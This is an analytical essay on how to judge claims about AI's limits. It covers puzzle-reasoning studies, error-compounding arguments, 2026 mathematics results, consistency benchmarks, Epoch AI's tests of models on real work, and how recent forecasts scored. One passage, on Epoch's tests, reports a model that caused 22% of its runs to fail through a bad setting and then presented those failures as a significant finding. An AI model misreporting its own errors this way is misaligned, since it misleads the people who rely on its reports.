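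*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, appeared within days as a reply. It pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. On the Tower of Hanoi, some models had stopped early, and their output said this was to avoid a very long answer. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, nearly all attempts succeeded.

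The point about River Crossing is decisive for the large puzzles, but the one about the Tower of Hanoi is less so. Lawsen ran only a few trials, and the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could remember without being able to carry out its steps. By Lawsen's own estimate, the models had room to list the moves for 12 or 13 disks, yet most of them failed before reaching nine disks.

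Later tests partly supported both sides. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable River Crossing puzzles. It reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. On the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time to rule out length as the cause, and the model still began to fail at about eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) likewise found that models failed without reaching their output limit.

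It is still true that reasoning models of 2025, working unaided, lost their place in long sequences of moves. The obvious fix is to let the model write a program for the moves and run it. If the claim is about the unaided model, it is fair to object that the computer is then solving the puzzle instead. But such a claim is not much use as a forecast of what AI will be unable to do, because developers routinely let models run programs.

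A year later, *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) made a more careful claim about the same puzzles. It argues that three properties limit what a model can learn about a puzzle: how local the effect of each move is, how many moves are available, and how quickly the solution gets longer. The claim covers only models that produce their output one piece at a time. Because it specifies both a scope and a mechanism, other researchers can look for a puzzle where its prediction fails.

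### Compounding errors and the proofs of 2026

A more general argument says that long chains of reasoning are bound to fail. If a model gets each small piece of its output right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the answer, the chance that an answer of *T* pieces is right is:

P(all correct) = p^T

Lawsen calculates that an answer made of 10,000 pieces is entirely right about 37% of the time if each piece is 99.99% accurate, and less than once in 20,000 attempts if each is 99.9% accurate. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this argument in talks in 2023 to claim that models that write one word at a time could not become reliable without a major redesign.

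The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that nobody can find and fix a mistake. If a checker catches every wrong step and the model tries that step again, then at 99.9% accuracy each step takes 1/0.999 attempts on average, and the model finishes 10,000 steps in about 10,010 attempts. This method fails if the model makes the same mistake every time or if no checker exists. Mathematics has very good checkers, such as Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof written in its formal language.

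Claims of a ceiling on AI also did worst in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The solution proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down and give infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a Lean proof, found with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed that had been open since 1859. Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

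Hardly anyone had expected this. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, did predict such progress, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

Marcus's remark was wrong, though it reflected a scientific position he has argued since *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), that neural networks need explicit machinery for handling symbols. A defender could point out that Lean is such machinery, so a hybrid system partly produced the proofs. That is a reasonable point about how to build reliable AI, but Schmidt's forecast was about what AI would achieve, and it did not exclude the use of Lean.

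OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, and reported solutions or progress on 372. As with the expert systems, the model's failures on the rest show little beyond what it did on one attempt.

### Simple questions and consistent answers

The same models still get easy things wrong, and researchers now measure this better than anyone did in the 1980s. Kelly and colleagues wrote 20 kinds of simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into 136 families of four slight variations and had each of 18 models answer every question six times without tools.

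The five best models gave the right answer 96–98% of the time. But Kelly and colleagues also grouped the questions into families of four, and a model passed a family only if it answered every question correctly on all four tries, 16 right answers in all. By that standard, the same models passed only 86% of families on average, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92%.

The fall from 97% to 86% is too small to be the result of random slips adding up. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 60% of the time. Its errors must therefore be concentrated on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra gave the right answer on one try 97.8% of the time and on at least one of four tries 97.9% of the time, so asking again hardly ever helped.

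Kelly and colleagues conclude that top models rarely fail for lack of ability, because they get at least one answer right in practically every family. This standard is generous, since it requires only one right answer out of 16, on any of four different questions. When a model failed a question in some family, it usually answered the other three correctly every time, which is more informative. This is a mild form of brittleness, since these models can fail when somebody rearranges a picture, whereas MYCIN failed on cases outside its field.

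It is less clear that people would be more consistent. Four people tried the first question of each family without calculators, and Kelly and colleagues kept only the questions that at least three of them solved. The four got 91% right on those questions. They did not try the variations. If a person was 91% accurate and made errors at random, they would get all four questions in a family right only 68% of the time, even with one try at each.

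People and models find different things hard. People made the fewest mistakes on pictures, but 73% of the models' wrong answers were visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow points. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the standard solution to a riddle whose key condition had been changed.

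That last error resembles an older complaint. *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, from the Princeton research centre CITP, records a discussion between the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Melanie Mitchell. One of them objects that AI systems have limited common sense because they "can't see outside the box they're in", and gives the example of playing rock-paper-scissors with a chatbot. The chatbot goes first, the person picks whatever beats its choice, and after several rounds the chatbot credits the person with reading robot minds. A developer could easily train a model to notice this trick, but that would fix only one case, like giving MYCIN a rule about cholera. The altered riddles are a better test because they cover many situations. They show that the fault still existed in late 2026, even though the best models passed 89% of the families on reasoning and language.

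These percentages don't describe everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a panel of earlier models had got it wrong. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it makes errors far more common in the test than in ordinary conversation.

### Real work and slow adoption

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested whether AI models could do its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as they would an employee's. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely leave the task to the model. In October 2026 the two leading models averaged 65%.

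One model planned a pilot experiment and set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the systems it was testing. An expert system could not have planned the experiment, but the model's mistake resembles MYCIN's in that the output gave no warning that anything was wrong.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

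The finding that no model has met the standard partly reflects how Epoch chooses its tasks. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators remove each task that models master, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. The Michie effect worked the same way, since people stopped counting a technique as AI once it was routine.

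Hong and colleagues suggest that this explains why AI has changed the economy less than its benchmark scores would imply. Work that meets 65% of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix the rest. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued instead that AI would transform the economy over decades, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly even when the technology works. Better test scores could not refute this claim, because it is about how AI is used.

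These explanations lead to different predictions. If quality limits adoption, companies should hand a task to a model soon after it can do the task properly, whereas if institutions are the obstacle, there should be a long delay. Epoch's charts fit the first prediction, but they cover a small group of AI researchers, among whom a delay was very unlikely anyway. MYCIN fits the second, since hospitals did not use it even after it had matched specialists.

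The evidence so far is mixed. In a 2026 survey by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five workers said AI now did all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. The most common such task was analysing data, at 7%. Todd reports that people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected, but that forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth. A year and a half is too short to settle a claim about decades. Its supporters would help make it testable by saying how much AI use, by which year, would count against it.

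### How recent forecasters did

Forecasts with dates are easier to score. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 narrow tasks, and Levermore (2023) checked the answers six and a half years later. The researchers had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and Levermore counted ten.

Levermore also calculated a *Brier score*, a standard measure of accuracy. For each forecast, it takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), squares it, and averages the results:

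Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − outcome)²

A perfect score is zero, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have done worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (about 0.27) or to come 1.5 times as soon (0.29).

This is a decent result, but it mostly reflects a good guess at the overall pace. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would be achieved, and gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. The researchers had some idea which tasks would come first, since four of the eight they thought at least 50% likely had been achieved, compared with six of the other 24. They expected faster progress in games and robotics than occurred, and slower progress in writing and coding.

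Their worst forecast was tested later. Their median estimate for when AI would prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals was 50 years, or 2066. AI produced proofs of that standard by 2026, about 40 years earlier than forecast. The wording also required AI to come up with the theorems, so it is debatable whether the 2026 results fully meet it. This error could not be seen in the overall score, and accurate forecasts five years ahead are weak evidence that forecasts fifty years ahead will be accurate.

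Todd scored forecasts made over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. AI researchers did better but still expected too little progress, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

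These misses are less independent than they look. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 forecasters did not know whether it would stay fast or slow down. Many, including Todd, guessed something in between. It stayed fast, which is largely why their forecasts for both mathematics and programming were too low. If it had slowed down, both forecasts would have been too high. Revenue also beat many forecasts, though Todd's own may turn out too high. The choice of subjects matters too, because Todd's examples are mostly company revenue and benchmark scores, which developers can aim at, and hardly include robots.

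A different selection of forecasts from the same period supports the opposite conclusion. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve of what it calls the loudest predictions about AI. Five had come due by August 2026, and only one of those had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other four overestimated AI's progress, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions are often extreme, so one would expect this result even if the typical forecaster was too cautious.

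A sample of the loudest sceptics would give yet another result. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked the record of a widely cited critic of the AI industry. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. That was a forecast about business, so its failure doesn't settle what AI can do.

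One of the boldest forecasts did fairly well. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described month by month how AI might come to exceed human abilities within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who had helped write the scenario, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. The dates for the scenario's most dramatic predictions had not yet arrived.

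The fairest records come from surveys that set their questions before anyone knows the answers, as those by AI Impacts and the speech researchers did. Someone who chooses forecasts afterwards can select ones that make either side look foolish.

### A procedure for judging claims about limits

The old mistakes suggest some checks to make before believing that AI cannot do something:

1. **Fix the scope.** Decide which of the four scopes the claim has, from one program to any machine, and whether the program may use tools.
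2. **Name the mechanism.** Ask why the failure would continue in the next version. If nobody can say, the failure is mainly evidence about the present one.
3. **List the cheap repairs.** Check whether each would fix a whole class of failures or only the example, as a rule about cholera would have done.
4. **Ask what rival explanations predict.** A failure that they all predict cannot choose between them, as the calculation with Bayes' rule showed, so look for a result on which they disagree.
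5. **Separate ability from use.** A program may pass every test and stay on the shelf, or sell well while making mistakes.
6. **Set a date and a test.** Write down in advance what would count as being wrong, as Lenat's team did for Cyc in 1985.

*Humanity's First Exam* supports the claim that most of the 18 models it tested can't reliably understand still images without tools. It gives little support to the broader claim that AI built with the same method can't reliably understand pictures, because similar models did so differently. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 90% of the families in the test's vision category, while the smallest Google model passed 4%.

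At least three mechanisms are possible. The models may reason badly about what they see, they may fail to pick out the details in the image, or, as Brooks might have said, they may lack something that only a body can provide. The evidence favours poor perception. If poor reasoning were the main problem, more reasoning should help a lot, but it raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the vision questions only from 67% to 70%, a small gain compared with the improvement in mathematics. *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial puzzles, also found that the most common error was misreading the image, followed by a wrong approach to the problem.

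The share of vision families passed rose from 31% to 62% between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and from 74% to 90% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, without either developer giving its model a body. These gains count against the explanation based on bodies, which predicts that models without one should stay poor at such tasks. A test with still pictures provides little evidence about physical skills such as nursing.

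Some repairs are simple. A model could enlarge part of a picture, or run a program that marks each object as it counts. Kelly and colleagues did not allow tools, so their test does not show how much this would help. Asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer would remove some random errors, but not those that a model makes every time. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions that ordinary people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses, so a repair that worked on only one test, such as Google's, would be weak evidence of a general fix.

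Whether a model's errors matter depends on the job. A company that reads gas meters from photographs could use a model that is wrong 2% of the time if it compares each reading with last month's. The same error rate would be unacceptable in a system that gives drugs to patients with nobody checking.

The claim could then become a forecast that, by the end of 2027, no publicly available model will pass more than 95% of the vision families without tools. Most of the questions are secret, so developers can't simply train on the answers. But there are only 51 families, so one or two odd questions could decide the result. A second test would help, and it should use a random sample of pictures that people actually ask models about. If researchers instead wrote new questions that the latest models fail, they would find a weakness every year, however good the models became. Given how fast scores rose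 in 2026, the forecast would probably be wrong.

### Testing the claim that no limit is near

Optimists should have to answer the same questions. In March 2025 Todd argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: training on more data, training by reward, letting models reason for longer, and building software that lets models act as agents. In October 2026 Todd judged that all four were still working.

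This claim is clearly limited to the present method of building AI, and it gives a date. Its mechanism is also plausible, since spending on computing is still growing quickly and scores have kept rising. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch's index, scoring above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

The weak point is what "working" means. Longer reasoning greatly improved performance on tasks with symbols but barely helped on tasks with pictures, so one of the four sources already does little for one kind of task. Just as a critic should look for easy repairs, an optimist should look for easy successes. Hong and colleagues note that developers sometimes train models for a particular benchmark. If rising scores came mainly from this practice, they should rise much faster on published tests than on work the developers have never seen. Two models with similar benchmark scores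 differed by 17 points on Epoch's tasks, which is a reason to check.

Progress could also slow for reasons other than a limit on what the method can do. XCON kept improving for as long as DEC would pay people to write its rules. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect the computing used for training and the number of people working on AI to grow more slowly in the next few years. They think this will slow progress unless AI takes over enough of the research to make up for it. If progress does slow, critics may blame a limit of language models for a slowdown caused by developers' budgets.

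Todd's claim needs a result that would count against it. Epoch could fix a set of unpublished work tasks now, keep tasks in the set after models master them, and test the best models every year. The claim would fail if scores rose less than half as much during 2028 as during 2027, while they were still well below 100% and computing had grown as fast as before.
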